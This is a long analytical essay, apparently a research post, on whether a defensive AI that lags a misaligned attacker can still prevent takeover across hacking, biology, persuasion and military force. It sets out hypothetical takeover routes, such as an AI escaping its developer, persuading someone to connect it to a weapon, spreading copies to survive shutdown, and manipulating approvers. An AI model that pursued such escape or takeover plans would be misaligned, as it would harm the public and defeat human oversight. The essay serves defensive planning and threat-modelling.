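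Real takeover plans probably fall between these extremes. The defender has to stop every route, but it can stop each one at the step it handles best. In the first table, the best step for stopping a plan that needs both hacking and persuasion is hacking, because the defender has no lag in software security. For a plan that needs both biology and persuasion, the best step is biology, where the defender lags by three months. If these are the only two routes, the defender has to tolerate a lag of only three months, even though its average lag is six months and its largest is 18.

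### Whether any one domain is enough

The forum post that compared private, police and military operators of a defensive AI calls the pessimistic case the *single domain theorem*. The defense fails if the attacker can win in even one domain that is sufficient for takeover. This is true by definition, so the dispute is about whether any such domain exists.

The post's example is an AI that escapes from its developer, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to fire again. The plan has only a few steps, but they involve hacking, persuasion and a military system. A defender strong in any one of these areas might be able to stop it.

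The post suggests that creating an extremely deadly pathogen might be sufficient, but leaves uncertain how capable an AI would have to be. A pathogen could kill most people, but an attacker that wanted to survive would also need robots or surviving workers to run power plants and repair data centers. An attacker that didn't care about surviving wouldn't need them. Since the defender also fails if humanity is destroyed, a pathogen could be enough to defeat it without being enough for a takeover.

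Persuasion is another candidate, because an AI that could talk officials into handing over power would not have to hack or fight anyone. But once other people noticed, it would have to keep enough of those officials loyal or control some force that could make them obey. Hacking could give an attacker money, computers and any weapons connected to a network, but not weapons kept offline.

Success in one domain can also make up for weakness in another. An attacker could use stolen money to hire biologists, or persuade an engineer to give it access that it couldn't get by hacking. Winning in one domain may therefore be sufficient if it lets the attacker obtain whatever else the plan requires. Defenders can make this harder, for example by requiring several people to approve dangerous purchases.

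Nobody has shown whether a lead in one domain is enough for an attacker to win. Until someone does, a defender that wants a high chance of safety should plan around the domain where it is furthest behind, unless it can show that every attack using that domain also depends on another domain it can defend.

### Which measurements are missing

Planning around the worst domain requires knowing which one it is. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* is the closest thing to a published capability profile, with separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general score of 155 and a math score of 160 does as well on math tests as a typical model with a general score of 160. At a growth rate of 14 points a year, its math is about four months ahead of its overall level.

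However, Epoch AI scales these scores so that every domain improves at the same overall rate. The scores can therefore show that one model is unusually good at math, but not whether AI is improving faster at math than at software engineering, or whether a defender's lag will grow faster in one domain than in another. The general ECI is also a poor guide to a specialized defender's capability, since Epoch AI warns that specialized models may score low despite being very capable in their own domain.

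Cybersecurity has the most tests, but they mostly measure attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, and only one was explicitly about defense. It has models read threat reports and write rules for detecting those threats in computer logs. The researchers concluded that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting known flaws, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. They couldn't tell how far ahead it was at finding flaws, partly because no benchmark for finding them in source code was still hard enough to separate the best models. Defenders need to be good at finding flaws more than at exploiting them, because they have to repair flaws before anyone exploits them.

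AISI's simulated networks also have no active defenders, and an attacking model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. A more useful test would have a weaker model defend a network against a stronger one and record how long the defender took to notice an intrusion, how many false alarms it raised and whether it repaired the damage in time. Repeating this with defenders three, six and twelve months behind the attacker would measure the tolerable lag directly, at least for that network.

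Defenders will also need to learn during a conflict, because an attacker may change its methods after each attempt. Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether models get better at a complex board game by playing it, and *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the first results suggest they struggle to. This weakness doesn't put the defender at a disadvantage if the attacker shares it. But if the attacker learned from experience and the defender didn't, the lag could grow with every attempt, and a test taken before the conflict wouldn't show that growth.

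## Whether a weaker AI can secure code against a stronger one

To break into a computer, an attacker usually needs a vulnerability, a flaw in a program that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended. The defender has to find and repair such flaws first. A simple model shows how much less capable than the attacker the defender can be and still do this.

### Counting the flaws that remain

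Suppose a system has N flaws. The attacker finds a share a of them, and the defender fixes a share d. If the two searches are independent, the number of flaws the attacker can use is about

$$N \times a \times (1-d)$$

If the attacker finds everything the defender finds and more besides, the number is

$$N \times (a-d)$$

If code has 200 flaws, an attacker finds 90% of them and a defender fixes 80%, the attacker can still use 36 flaws when the two sides find them independently. That number falls to 20 if the attacker finds every flaw the defender fixes, and rises to 40 if their findings overlap as little as possible.

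Now suppose the defender catches up and also fixes 90%. If both sides find the same flaws, the attacker has none left to use. If their searches are independent, the attacker still finds 18 that the defender missed, so equal skill doesn't fully protect the defender.

The attacker may need only one flaw, so the defender has to aim to leave none. The table shows how thorough the defender must be if their searches are independent and the attacker finds 90% of the flaws.

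| Flaws in the system | Share to fix so that one usable flaw remains on average | Share to fix for a 90% chance that none remains |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 94.4% | 99.4% |
| 200 | 99.4% | 99.94% |
| 2,000 | 99.94% | 99.994% |

Each time the number of flaws grows tenfold, the share the defender can miss falls to a tenth of what it was. In every row, the defender has to be more thorough than the attacker. If the attacker finds everything the defender finds, the defender only has to match the attacker, but very closely. With 200 flaws, it would have to fix 89.95% to have a 90% chance of leaving nothing usable. As long as a single flaw is enough for the attacker, both versions of the model are consistent with van Merwijk's thesis that defense takes about as much ability as attack.

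### Several layers

Many systems have several layers of protection, and an attacker has to get through every layer. Suppose a system has 15 flaws, five in each of three layers, and the attacker again finds 90% of the flaws, independently of the defender.

| Share the defender fixes | Attacker's chance if any one flaw is enough | Attacker's chance if it needs a flaw in every layer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 25% |
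| 95% | 50% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 13% | 0.009% |

A defender that fixes 95% of the flaws in each of three layers is much safer than one that fixes 99% in a single layer. But extra layers help little when each contains many flaws. If each layer had 50 flaws and the defender fixed 80% of them, the attacker would almost certainly find a way through all three.

Large organizations also have many routes into their systems. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) calls this an "OR of ANDs" because an attacker needs only one path but must succeed at every step on it. If a defender that fixes 99% of its flaws has 1,000 separate paths like the one in the table, the attacker's chance rises from 0.009% to about 8%. The calculation also assumes that the layers fail independently. If all three run the same operating system, one flaw could open them all.

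### When both sides search harder

The first formula comes from Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, who asked what happens when both sides invest more. They measured each side's effort by the number of flaws it can expect to find. If there are 200 flaws and both sides make the same effort, the attacker's supply of usable flaws first grows and then shrinks:

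| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 20 | 18 |
| 100 | 50 |
| 180 | 18 |
| 200 | 0 |

This is because, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argued, limited searches tend to find different flaws, while a thorough search leaves little to find. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a border wall. A wall along half the border does little good because the attacker goes around it, but doubling its length closes the gap.

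In the same model, suppose the defender lags and makes only half the attacker's effort. By the time the attacker has found all 200 flaws, the defender has fixed 100. The attacker can use the other 100, twice the peak under equal effort. But if both sides then double their effort, the defender finds the rest and the attacker has none left to use. If effort doubles every four months, the defender finishes its search four months after the attacker.

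In this model, the number of flaws is finite, so a defender can eventually fix them all, however far it lags behind the attacker. The danger is that a capable attacker could do a great deal of harm in the months before then.

The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that finding the last flaw is as easy as finding the first. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the pattern holds under reasonable changes to these assumptions. They expect defense to have a decisive advantage if tools can find most flaws faster than developers create new ones. They also suggest that the flaws found by different automated tools may overlap more than those found by human experts working separately, which would help the defender.

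Other kinds of conflict may never reach the stage that favors defense. If each attacking missile faces two interceptors and each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting, about one missile in 11 gets through. Ten missiles against 20 interceptors would land about one hit, and 100 against 200 would land about nine. Software is different because a defender that fixes a flaw once can protect every copy of the program.

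Whether software is near the turning point is an empirical question. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Eric Rescorla doubted that attackers often rediscover the flaws that defenders find. If he was right, defensive searching would be nearly useless. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reports a later model's estimates that attackers' and defenders' finds overlapped by 9% in young software and 0.8% in mature software. If the two sides search independently, defenders find the same share of the attackers' flaws as of all flaws, so the 0.8% overlap would mean that defenders had found under 1% of the flaws in mature software. Both works predate today's AI tools, which search far more thoroughly.

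### What the defender has and the attacker lacks

A company can read its own source code, the human-readable version of a program, while an attacker may have only the finished product. The company can also search for flaws before release, when fixing one doesn't require millions of users to install an update. These advantages shrink for open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the evidence inconclusive on whether publishing code helps attackers or defenders more.

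Owners can also redesign a system. Suppose the defender rewrites part of the program to eliminate 140 of the 200 flaws. With a at 90% and d at 80%, the number of usable flaws falls from 36 to about 11, even though the defender is no better at finding flaws. An attacker can't restore the eliminated flaws, but the rewrite may introduce new ones.

Developers can also give defenders a stronger AI before anyone else gets it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing and committed up to $100 million in free use of the model. It added about 150 organizations in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In September, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI similarly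 limited the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month, its partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Several said they were finding flaws over ten times faster than before.

These programs put defenders level with the strongest AI or ahead of it, so they provide little evidence about a defender that is behind. They also depend on the strongest model not being the attacker.

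Mozilla's experience with Firefox is closer to a test of a lagging defender. Mozilla searched Firefox 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview. The second search led it to fix 271 vulnerabilities, more than ten times as many as the first. If we treat Opus 4.6 as the defender and Mythos Preview as the attacker, the defender fixed at most 27 flaws and left about 271 for the attacker, so it found at most 9% of the total, far below the 80% in the first example. The comparison is imperfect because the code changed between versions and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. Still, it is evidence against assuming that a slightly weaker model finds nearly everything a stronger one does.

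### Proofs that a weaker system can check

With formal verification, a defender doesn't have to be better than the attacker at searching for flaws. Developers write a specification, an exact mathematical description of what a program should do, and then prove that the code always does it. Finding the proof can take great skill, but a small, simple program can check it mechanically. A weak defender could therefore ask a much stronger AI for a proof, even if it didn't trust that AI, and check the proof itself.

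The best-known example is the seL4 kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs apart. In 2009, researchers in Australia finished a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do exactly what their specification requires. The proof rules out whole classes of programming error that attackers commonly exploit. If its assumptions hold, the code contains no such errors for even a superintelligence to find, so N is zero in the flaw-search model and the attacker's skill makes no difference.

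But the specification may be wrong. If it gives a maintenance account access to every file, the verified code will give an intruder who takes over that account the same access. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, similarly argues that machine-checked proofs in mathematics depend heavily on how the theorem is stated, and that judging the statement often requires a human expert. A stronger AI could try to mislead a defender with a valid proof of a statement slightly different from the one the defender needed.

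The proof also assumes that the hardware works as described. In 2018, researchers revealed flaws in common processors that could let one program read another's data even if the software had no errors. The proof doesn't cover the programs that run on top of the kernel, although the kernel can limit the damage they do. It also doesn't cover people, and an attacker may be able to talk an administrator into handing over a password.

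Most software remains unverified because proving it correct takes too much labor. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, or one person-year for every 435 lines of code. At that rate, a system with ten million lines would need about 23,000 person-years. AI that writes proofs could greatly reduce this labor, even if it lags behind the attacker, because a given program is no harder to prove correct when the attacker is more capable.

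### Buterin's endgame

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin argued that the "endgame" of cybersecurity strongly favors defense. He cited the falling number of bugs per thousand lines of carefully written code, and sandboxing, which confines a program to limit the harm a flaw can do. He accepted that a superintelligent bug finder would discover many flaws if only the attacker had it, but argued that if such tools are widely available, developers can run them on every change and remove the flaws before release.

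Buterin expected two kinds of bug to survive. Some arise because human intentions are complicated and hard to specify, and others remain in code that isn't critical to security, where companies would rather add features than fix bugs. He thought neither kind would let an attacker take over the systems that keep people alive. This seems too confident about the first kind. The rules for who may shut down a power station in an emergency are complicated, and a mistake in them could be as useful to an attacker as a programming error.

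An attacker benefits from the total number of flaws, which depends on the amount of code as well as the bug rate. If the rate halves while the amount of code doubles, the total stays the same.

Buterin acknowledged that he is more optimistic than most security experts. He replied to those who disagreed that *AI 2027* imagines 100 million superintelligent copies thinking 2,400 times faster than people. If they can't write code without security flaws, he argued, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario claims. This is a good argument that such code is possible, but in the scenario those copies belong to the attacker. A defender needs either its own AI that is capable enough to write such code or a way to check code that the attacker's AI has written.

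He also called for much higher hardware standards, with factories designed so that people can verify critical components during production. This would address one gap in the seL4 proof, but replacing the world's chips would take much longer than updating its software.

Among the critics, Healey wrote in *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* (2021) that attackers had held the advantage for decades and that reversing it would take innovations that work across the whole internet. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah argued in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that offensive uses of AI are often easier to develop and deploy, because exploiting an existing flaw takes less coordination than building a comprehensive defense. The security expert Alex Stamos, quoted in DefenderMate's *Offense scales compute, defense scales headcount*,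 raised the possibility that no code in older languages that allow memory errors is secure against superintelligent bug finders.

These objections mostly concern today's software and the transition away from it, while Buterin was describing the end of that transition. Both could be right, in which case the defender's prospects would depend on how much old code was still running when the attacker appeared. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* deals with organizations that are slow to adopt new defenses. A hospital that runs outdated software has a large lag however good the best defensive AI is, and an attacker could use the hospital's computers to reach other targets.

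### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

In the flaw-search model, d is the share of flaws the defender fixes, which equals the share it finds multiplied by the share of those it repairs. Suppose the defender finds 80% of 200 flaws but repairs only half of what it finds. Then d is 40%, and an attacker that finds 90% of the remaining flaws can use 108. If the defender found every flaw but still repaired only half, the attacker could use 90. If it still found 80% but repaired all of them, the attacker could use only 36.

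Recent evidence suggests that repairing flaws is now the bottleneck in securing software. By May 2026, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview, which reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed that about 91% were real flaws and 62% were serious. Anthropic had passed 530 serious flaws on to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

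By November, the gap had grown. The security company VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings on Anthropic's public list, with only 217 marked as fixed. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also notes that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. Taken at face value, these figures mean that maintainers had repaired about 0.6% of the reported flaws. A rival with a similar model could presumably find many of the rest.

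The true share is probably higher. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the list leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Some projects also fix flaws without announcing it, and some findings are minor or wrong. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. False alarms are a bigger burden for a defender than for an attacker, because maintainers have to assess each report, while an attacker can discard whatever doesn't work.

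Many maintainers are unpaid. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript software, paused its security work for almost three weeks from mid-September to give volunteers a rest (Gascón, 2026, *Newsletter #017*). It still published 34 vulnerabilities that month, its highest monthly total so far.

Companies that repair their own code are much faster than volunteers. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for businesses, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model less capable than Mythos Preview, to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Here, a weaker AI that was allowed to change the code led to more fixes than a stronger one whose findings could only be reported to volunteers.

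### From a public flaw to an attack

A fix doesn't protect users until they install it. The usual convention is to keep a flaw secret for 90 days after its discovery or, if a fix comes sooner, for about 45 days after the fix. The delay gives users time to update before attackers learn the details.

Attacks can begin soon after disclosure. Browne and colleagues, cited by Rescorla, found that the total number of exploits grew roughly with the square root of the time since a flaw became public. At that rate, about a fifth of the first year's exploits come in the first two weeks and half within 90 days. These data are more than 20 years old, and Anthropic expects models like Mythos Preview to make finding and exploiting flaws much faster and cheaper. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI,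 Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

Keeping a flaw secret protects only against attackers that would otherwise learn of it from its disclosure. A superintelligence that found the flaw first could exploit it while the defender searched for it, wrote a fix and persuaded people to install the fix. A more capable defender would find the flaw sooner and perhaps write the fix faster, but people might not install it any sooner. Automatic updates would speed up installation, although an attacker that gained control of the update system could reach every user at once.

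### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Recent work in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them, tests what happens when a more capable AI looks for weaknesses. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Mythos Preview had helped researchers find a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and a better attack on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither finding affected systems in use.

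In a joint statement on the December findings, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that tests of their unreleased models had exposed weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods now in use online. Each company made its discovery independently. Because the weaknesses lie in the mathematics behind these methods, they are as old as the methods themselves. The companies are withholding their methods and say there is no immediate threat to the public.

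This supports the view that defenders need near parity. Human experts had examined these systems and missed the flaws, so a weaker searcher's failure to find a flaw is limited evidence that none exists. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system has a hidden flaw. If an AI that would find it 90% of the time finds nothing, that chance falls to about 2%. If the AI would find it only 30% of the time, the chance is still about 15%. So a defender that lags far behind can't be sure which of its defenses are sound.

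But the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which rest on different mathematics. Cryptographers designed these standards before these models existed, to resist future quantum computers. The defense also held against this attack, which its designers didn't know about.

The protection cryptography offers may not last forever. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 30, 2026) examines a separate set of Anthropic's results, which concern the mathematics behind some of the new standards. The attack they describe would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already far out of reach, but the group of cryptographers expects others to improve it. Some of the results also strengthened the case for a related but less efficient family of methods, so a powerful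 AI can help defenders identify safe methods as well as vulnerable ones.

CIRG recommends combining two methods based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. If each had an independent 10% chance of failing over the next decade, the chance that both failed would be 1%. The group also recommends designing systems so that their owners can replace a method quickly.

Replacing existing encryption is the slow part. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish switching their own systems to quantum-resistant encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. US federal agencies have until 2030, after an executive order moved their deadline up from 2035 (Otto 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

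A defender's lag in capability matters more the faster it can replace its systems. Suppose a misaligned AI found the weaknesses six months before defenders did. If agencies then took four years to switch, they would be exposed for 54 months. Eliminating the lag would cut that to 48 months, a reduction of only a ninth. For a company that could switch in six months, it would halve the exposure, from 12 months to six.

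Secrets are harder to protect, because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them later. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a notice in which the US National Security Agency says that adversaries are already doing this. If a record must stay secret for ten years and its owner keeps using the old encryption method until 2030, that method must remain unbroken until 2040. Later improvements in the defender's AI can't protect messages the attacker has already copied.

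## Biology, persuasion and military force

Defenses against disease, manipulation and armies usually take longer to put in place than a software patch, which a developer can send around the world in a day. How large a capability lag these defenses can tolerate depends on whether they work without anyone understanding the attack, how long people need to deploy them, and whether a smarter attacker can get around them.

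### Slowing a disease down

A disease's reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each case infects. An outbreak grows if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin estimates that existing kinds of technology could divide R by 10 to 20. Cleaner air would divide it by 4, rapid testing so that infected people can quarantine by 3, and a general boost to the immune system of the airways by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18.

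Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, has an R of about 15 where nobody is immune. An 18-fold reduction would lower R to 0.83, so 100 cases would lead to 83 more, then 69, and the outbreak would end after about 600 cases in all. A tenfold reduction, the low end of Buterin's range, would lower R only to 1.5, and the standard epidemic model predicts that about 58% of people would eventually catch the disease.

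Clean air helps protect against a disease even if nobody has identified it. Testing for such a disease is harder, because PCR, the usual laboratory method, detects only genetic sequences that the test's designers already know. Buterin would therefore monitor the environment with methods that can also detect unknown viruses.

Slower spread also gives a lagging defender more time. Suppose monitoring first detects a disease when 0.1% of people have it, and each round of infection takes 12 days. With an R of 15, over 20% of people would have it 24 days later. With an R of 1.5, reaching that level would take more than five months. An AI that needed three months to produce and distribute a treatment would be in time if R were 1.5, but even a month would be too long if R were 15.

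### What the estimate leaves out

Multiplying the three factors assumes that each defense works everywhere. If a share c of transmission happens in rooms with air-cleaning equipment, and the equipment divides transmission there by k, it divides transmission overall by

$$\frac{1}{(1-c) + c/k}$$

If half of all transmission happens in treated rooms, even perfect equipment only halves R. The combined factor then drops from 18 to 9, so a disease with an R of 15 still spreads because its R falls only to 1.7. To get Buterin's factor of 4, people would have to treat the rooms where at least 75% of transmission happens, which would probably include many homes.

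The estimate also covers only contagious airborne diseases. A poison has no reproduction number, and air filters don't protect against contaminated food or water. Buterin adds that his arguments about biology don't cover mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules) or mosquito-sized drones, though he doubts that either could give an attacker a sudden and complete victory.

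Several simultaneous releases would be a further problem. With an R of 0.83, each person infected directly by a release leads to about six cases, including their own. The outbreak therefore stays limited if the attacker infects a hundred people, but not if it infects millions. Buterin expects monitoring to catch such attacks early, but early detection would help only if people could respond before most of the harm was done.

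### Lamps in nursing homes

The best recent evidence on cleaning the air comes from trials of ultraviolet light in nursing homes. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of lamps in the common areas of four Australian homes. Researchers switched the lamps on in some areas and off in others, swapping every six weeks for 110 weeks. They counted 248 respiratory infections with the lamps off and 227 with them on. The estimated infection rate was 9% lower with the lamps on, but the plausible range ran from 23% lower to 9% higher. A second analysis, of the trend over the whole trial, found a statistically significant reduction of 12%.

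A 9% reduction divides infections by 1.1, and even the most favorable end of the range divides them by 1.3. If cleaner air divided R by 1.1 instead of 4, Buterin's three defenses together would divide it by about 5, and a disease with an R of 15 would still have an R of 3. The trial didn't test his estimate directly, because it measured infections rather than R and left the bedrooms untreated. But any real installation would also leave many rooms untreated.

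Far-UVC, a newer kind of lamp, may do better. According to *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics*, it inactivates a wide variety of pathogens but barely penetrates living skin or eyes, so people can leave it on in occupied rooms. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 Danish homes, which had 635 residents in total. Infections that needed hospital treatment were 88% less frequent in a home with lamps in its common rooms, but only 31% less frequent in a home with lamps in the bedrooms too.

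More lamps should have helped more, so other differences between the homes probably explain part of the result. The researchers didn't assign homes at random, only one home received each treatment, and the home with the better result also cleaned its common rooms more often than most. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the lamp manufacturer. The researchers call the findings preliminary.

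Disinfecting air as it passes through a building's air conditioning has had mixed results. *Environmental Disinfection in Long-Term Care Facilities* describes a study of 81 nursing homes that installed ultraviolet purifiers in their air conditioning. COVID-19 cases fell by 1.69 per 1,000 residents per week, which was not statistically significant. Another system, which combined ultraviolet light with chemical filters, showed a benefit.

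A French trial described in *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* has a stronger design. Some of its devices contain hidden filters that block the ultraviolet light, so neither residents nor staff can tell which ones work. The trial needed 848 devices for the common areas of 12 homes, or about 70 per home. Equipping a whole country would take factories and electricians years unless robots did much of the work, so people would need to start before a dangerous AI exists.

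### Can a weaker AI protect people from a persuader?

Simple versions of Buterin's loyal AI adviser already exist. Taiwan's Message Checker app, for example, checks links and rumors on a person's own phone.

Experiments from 2025 show that AI can already persuade people well. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 online. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties, a lead of about 100 Elo points.

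In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 AI models. Training a model specifically to persuade made it as much as 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it as much as 27% more persuasive. Models trained with ten times as much computing power shifted people's opinions by only about 1.6 percentage points more. A defender with less computing power might therefore not be far behind in persuasion. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so an adviser that sticks to the truth might have to avoid some of those methods.

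These were short conversations about political opinions. An attacker could spend months winning someone's trust before asking for anything important.

### The person still has to choose

An adviser helps only if the person believes it over the persuader. Kokotajlo doubted that a trustworthy adviser would exist in time. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied that it matters more whether people can tell which AIs are aligned. Lifland thought that a superintelligence could probably keep people from learning how to tell, but that an AI only somewhat smarter than people might find this difficult.

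One proposed method is debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides and a person decides. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested it in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two AIs of equal ability argued for different answers to questions about a story that the human judges couldn't read. The judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

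If we treat each debate as a game, the truthful side's 88% win rate corresponds to an advantage of about 345 Elo points. If being right gave the same advantage against a stronger opponent, an honest adviser could be 345 points weaker than the persuader and still win half the arguments. To win 90% of them, it would have to be about 35 points stronger than the persuader. So a weaker adviser could make manipulation much less reliable, but a person who relied on it for a single critical decision would still be in danger.

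The advantage of being right could be smaller in practice than in the experiment, where the AIs could quote the story and a program checked that the quotes were real. No similar text could settle whether an AI is planning a takeover. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Finnveden expected debate to stop working at some level of capability, because the AIs may know things that people can't check and a dishonest AI can make an argument too complicated for anyone to find the mistake.

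### Rules that require several people

Organizations can also make persuasion less useful by requiring several people to approve a dangerous action. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater's summary of their work at RAND, describes an AI trying to intercept a message between two people. As the AI becomes more capable, the people add protections, ending with a one-time pad, which combines the message with a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. Without the key, even a superintelligence can't work out the message, because the encrypted text could equally well stand for any message of that length. It could still try to persuade someone to hand over the key.

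Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that persuasion can fail and that each attempt risks exposing the attacker. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of persuading any one person, and each person decides independently. If it needs five particular people, its chance of persuading them all is about 3%. The other 97% of the time, at least one person refuses and can raise the alarm. But if any five of 20 employees can approve the action, the AI has a 99% chance of persuading enough of them, as long as nobody who refuses reports it. The decisions might not be independent, though, because the same argument could work on several colleagues.

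*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a response to the RAND work, calls this approach promising but unproven. It describes an experiment in which Yudkowsky played an AI and often, though not always, talked a human gatekeeper into releasing it. The post also expresses doubt that people could guard everything an attacker might use, from nuclear weapons and power plants to food, water and self-driving cars. Still, an approval rule doesn't require the defender to understand the attacker's argument, so it should tolerate more lag than an adviser can.

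### The robot army

Good defenses against hacking and disease wouldn't protect a country from invasion. In Kokotajlo's example, France faces robots and drones from American and Chinese factories. The French economy is about a fifteenth the size of the American and Chinese economies combined. If robot production were proportional to the size of the economy, France's robots would have to be 15 times as good as the attacker's for an even fight under Lanchester's linear law, and 225 times as good under the square law.

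A capability lag would be a smaller problem for France than its small size. If both sides' robot forces doubled every year, starting six months late would leave France with a force about 30% smaller than if it had started on time. Matching the attacker's AI wouldn't make up for having a fifteenth of the robots. By the same arithmetic, defenders who controlled most of the factories would have the advantage.

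Buterin hopes that local control of physical security can keep people from having to face a single army. Finnveden doubts that American police forces with their own AI could compete with the national military's AI. Dividing the military among several AI systems might not be enough either, because Finnveden thinks they could all be misaligned even if they were developed entirely separately. If only one of three equally large forces was aligned and the other two attacked it together, it would need twice their quality to match them under Lanchester's linear law and four times their quality under his square law.

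Better planning could also give an attacker a sudden advantage. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, discusses military traps, which are moves that look attractive at first but turn out badly several steps later. Suppose the defender can plan eight steps ahead and the attacker twelve. The defender will avoid a trap that becomes visible after six steps but not one that becomes visible after ten. A small lag may therefore do no harm until it grows past some threshold, and then do a great deal of harm.

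### Deterrence without parity

Nuclear weapons have let much weaker countries deter stronger ones. North Korea has roughly 50 warheads and the United States has several thousand, but an American attack would be extremely risky because even one surviving weapon could destroy a city.

Suppose a country has 50 weapons, each with a 10% chance of surviving a surprise attack. If each survivor has a 50% chance of reaching its target, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 92%. If better sensors and faster strikes cut each weapon's chance of survival to 1%, that figure falls to 22%. The outcomes may not be independent, though, since a new way to detect submarines, for example, could expose all of a country's submarines at once.

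A RAND paper on AI and nuclear war (2020) describes finding every enemy launcher as extremely difficult but immensely valuable. States might therefore try it even if this alarmed their rivals, and the fear that one of them had succeeded could matter as much as the real capability. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, sensors would have made a century of progress at the old pace, but the United States would still be introducing submarines designed to hide from today's sensors.

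Deterrence also works differently against an AI than against a country. An AI might keep copies in many places, so people could not be sure of destroying it. Retaliation could kill millions of people who had nothing to do with the attack. Strikes on data centers might threaten an AI while it still depended on them, but *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

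People also have to know whom to retaliate against. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise, run four times at RAND, in which participants advised the US president after AI agents launched a worldwide cyberattack. They wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. If a misaligned AI could make its attack look like China's, nuclear weapons might endanger the defenders themselves.

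### Fighting an AI that has already spread

Many participants in RAND's exercise thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once rogue agents had spread so widely. Vermeer's study of ways to eliminate such an AI shows why.

The electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion could damage electronics, but a windowless metal building weakens the pulse tenfold. Covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, which other nuclear powers might mistake for the start of a war. The damage to power grids and communications could also hurt people more than the AI.

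Shutting down the internet would be difficult too. The system that translates website names into numerical addresses depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organizations, nine of them American. If all the root servers went offline, most name lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting the physical connections would mean disabling over 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Satellites and private links would still carry some traffic.

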